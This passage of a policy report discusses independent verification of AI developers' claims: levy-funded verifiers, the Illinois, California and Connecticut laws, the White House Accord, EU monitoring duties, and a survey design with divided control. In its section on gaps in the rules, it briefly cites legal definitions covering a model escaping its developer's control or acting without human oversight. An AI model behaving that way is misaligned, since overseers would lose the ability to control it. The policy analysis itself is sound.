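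| US accounting oversight board | Public companies, through a compulsory levy | Companies cannot refuse to pay | Companies still hire their own auditors |
| Proposed fund for AI verifiers | AI companies, through a compulsory levy | A fund administrator chooses and pays the verifier | Legislators would have to create it |

Since 1992, American drug companies have also paid compulsory fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. These fees and the accounting levy show that an industry can be made to pay for its own oversight. Neither takes away companies' control over who produces the original evidence, since drug companies still run their own trials. The Gujarat experiment is the closest precedent for assigning evaluators to companies.

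Under the proposal, verifiers would bid for a job by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. An independent committee would reject inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several verifiers qualified, they could take turns. A developer could object to a verifier that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay the verifier as it completed each stage, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults. It would also set money aside for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original verifier could block a repeat.

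A levy could be proportional to revenue. Suppose the fund needs $40 million a year, and one developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, another $12 billion, and 16 smaller ones $500 million each. A levy of 0.1% would raise the money, with the largest developer paying $20 million and each small one $500,000. If contributions were voluntary, the largest developer could halve the fund's income by leaving. A compulsory levy removes that threat, though the developer could still lobby legislators for a lower rate.

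The scheme needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, certifiers, an arbitrator and several other institutions, many of which do not exist. That may be reasonable for AI that screens job applicants, but it would be far too elaborate for a survey about an email assistant. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing is sometimes enough. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which would presumably welcome a larger role for independent evaluation.

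### The rules so far

American lawmakers have taken up the idea of outside verification quickly, but the measures differ greatly in what they require.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must use an outsider | What gets checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Compliance with rules on safety frameworks and reports |
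| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Nobody | Risks of AI systems and models |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, creating a pilot | Nobody | AI systems, against state standards |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | Measures against catastrophic risk |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitments | Six signatories, by their own promise | Safety controls on models |
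| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Nobody, for routine monitoring | Performance of high-risk systems in use |

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies to hire an auditor every year from 2028 if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, and met the Act's other reporting duties, but does not have to test any model. Since the developer writes the framework, including the thresholds for dangerous abilities, it could pass the audit by setting a lax threshold and keeping to it.

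The developer also chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings, but an auditor could apparently still earn most of its income from one client. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the work to be done on its premises. The developer then publishes a redacted report and explains what kind of material it removed and why. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy.

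*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also reports that the state's emergency agency can charge large developers a proportional fee to cover the cost of running the Act. Illinois could in principle extend this fee to pay for auditors that the state assigns.

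California's law on verifiers gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for becoming one (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). This deadline applies to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues treat it as the date by which verifiers must be designated. The law expressly does not require anyone to hire a verifier. Companies have some incentive to do so, because a court considering whether a company's AI caused harm can take an audit into account, although the audit does not settle the case.

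In California, a verifier may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, provided the fee does not depend on the result. Each year, it must report its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the state, but it need not report its findings. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, CIO Dive reports.

Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's pilot lets the state approve up to five verifiers. The pilot covers whole AI systems rather than only the models inside them, so it is closer to everyday use than most of the other US measures. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

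Under the proposed FRONTIER AI Act, the Department of Commerce would license verifiers to assess very large developers every six months. A separate discussion draft in Congress would protect verifiers from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. This would stop a developer from suing over an unwelcome report, but also make it harder to hold a careless verifier responsible.

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord with the Trump administration in September 2026. Each company promised to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. Each is also due to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors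 to ‘monitor model safety’* that these promises are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are internal, so the companies will presumably write them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who can act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules. But without such rules, a firm that helped design a developer's controls could apparently also audit them.

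Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to write a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. Of the measures in the table, only this one requires continuous measurement of deployed products, and it assigns that work to the developer.

The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts.

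### What the rules leave out

Almost none of this covers the surveys, ratings and dashboards that customers see. Illinois, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, acted in certain criminal ways without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. If 300 companies each spent $3.6 million a year on 10,000 AI licences because a dashboard greatly overstated the time they save, they would together waste more than $1 billion a year, but this would not count as a catastrophic risk.

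The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their safety frameworks. A misleading claim about hours saved would fall under ordinary laws on advertising and contracts. Microsoft, which supplies the assisted-hours dashboard, is not one of the six companies that signed the White House Accord.

European law comes closer because it depends on how people use a system. An assistant that drafts emails is not normally high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants is, even if both use the same model. But the monitoring duty is about whether a high-risk system still meets the law's requirements, so a hiring manager would not learn from that monitoring whether the system saved any time.

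Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus on the most powerful models could produce evaluators who are good at answering developers' questions but not those of the organisations using AI. They cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one business function. Those organisations need to know how AI affects their work, staff and customers, which a test for bioweapons knowledge does not measure.

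### Whether everyday measurement should stay with developers

There is a good case for letting developers keep control of these measurements. A company that buys too many licences can cancel them, so the mistake is easier to reverse than the release of a pathogen. Skilled evaluators are scarce, and those checking satisfaction surveys are unavailable to check dangerous models. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite research in which respondents thought verifiers would be useful mainly where the possible harm was severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was inadequate.

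Cost also matters, especially for small companies. Suppose an outside survey costs $40,000. A company with 200 licences at $30 a month each pays $72,000 a year, so the survey would add more than half to its bill. For a company with 20,000 licences, it would add about 0.6%. Requiring every customer to commission an outside survey would therefore waste a lot of money, and some small firms would probably give up on measurement.

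The case for change is that these figures affect people who had no part in buying the product. The invented employee's Copilot log could support an estimate of either 22 or 2.8 assisted hours in 28 days, depending on the factors used. If 1,000 employees had the same log, the larger estimate would be equivalent to nearly 140 full-time jobs and the smaller one to fewer than 20. Managers who used the dashboard to plan redundancies could cut far too many jobs, and cancelling the licences later would not restore those jobs.

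Developers' figures also enter public debate, where journalists and officials can repeat OpenAI's figure for time saved without knowing that it is based on self-reports. No single customer has much reason to pay for a better national estimate, so a government statistical office could reasonably produce one.

The arguments against compulsory verification of everyday measurement seem stronger than the arguments against openness. Developers could publish every question, factor and denominator at little cost, and let customers change them. Large buyers could ask for this in their contracts without waiting for legislation, and governments, which buy a lot of software, could make it a condition of purchase. Outside verification would then be reserved for figures that inform serious decisions, such as mass redundancies.

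### A survey with divided control

A large customer can also divide the five decisions so that nobody controls all of them. Suppose a company pays $1.8 million a year for 5,000 licences for an AI assistant, and about 3,000 of the licence holders used it last month. The company wants to know how much time the assistant saves per licence before deciding whether to renew.

| Decision | Who makes it | How others can check |
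|---|---|---|
| What to ask | The customer's internal audit team | Staff and the developer see the questions beforehand |
| Whom to include | An outside survey firm | The firm reports the numbers invited and answering |
| When | The survey firm, in a written plan | The developer supplies a log of when each invitation appeared |
| How to score | The survey firm, by a formula fixed in advance | The audit team recalculates from anonymous answers |
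| What to publish | The contract, signed before the survey | Managers and staff receive the same totals on the same day |

The audit team asks whether work takes less or more time overall with the assistant, giving equal room to both answers, and how often people have to correct serious mistakes. It also records in advance the average time saving that would justify renewing all the licences. The developer can point out a confusing question but cannot change it.

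The survey firm randomly selects 600 active users and 400 inactive ones. It emails all the inactive users, because they would never see a message inside the assistant, and a random half of the active users. The developer shows an invitation to the other 300 active users when they first open the assistant on a chosen day. The invitation links to the survey firm's website, so the answers do not pass through the developer's systems and the employer never sees names.

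Suppose that in a survey, 300 active users report saving an average of 1.5 hours a week and 120 inactive users report saving none. Averaging all 420 answers gives about 1.1 hours, which is too high because active users were more likely to reply. Weighting the groups by their true sizes, with active users holding 60% of licences, gives 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 hours per licence. If active users' answers have a standard deviation of 3 hours, the margin of random error is about 0.2 hours either way. A survey shown only inside the assistant would have reached only active users and given an estimate of 1.5 hours.

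The random split between email and in-product invitations also tests whether the way people are invited affects their answers. If 150 people in each half reply, the comparison can reliably detect only differences of about an hour or more, so it could miss a subtler problem. The customer can check who counts as active against its own sign-in records instead of relying on the developer.

The survey would cost $40,000, about 2% of the annual bill. Users would still have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and the audit team may know that senior managers want a good result. The company also couldn't compare itself with the developer's other customers unless it added one or two of the developer's standard questions at the end.

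Anthropic's editable survey tool comes closest to allowing this, but the survey firm would have to collect the answers itself to keep administrators from seeing them. OpenAI's customers would have to email their own survey, so they could not reach people while they are using ChatGPT.
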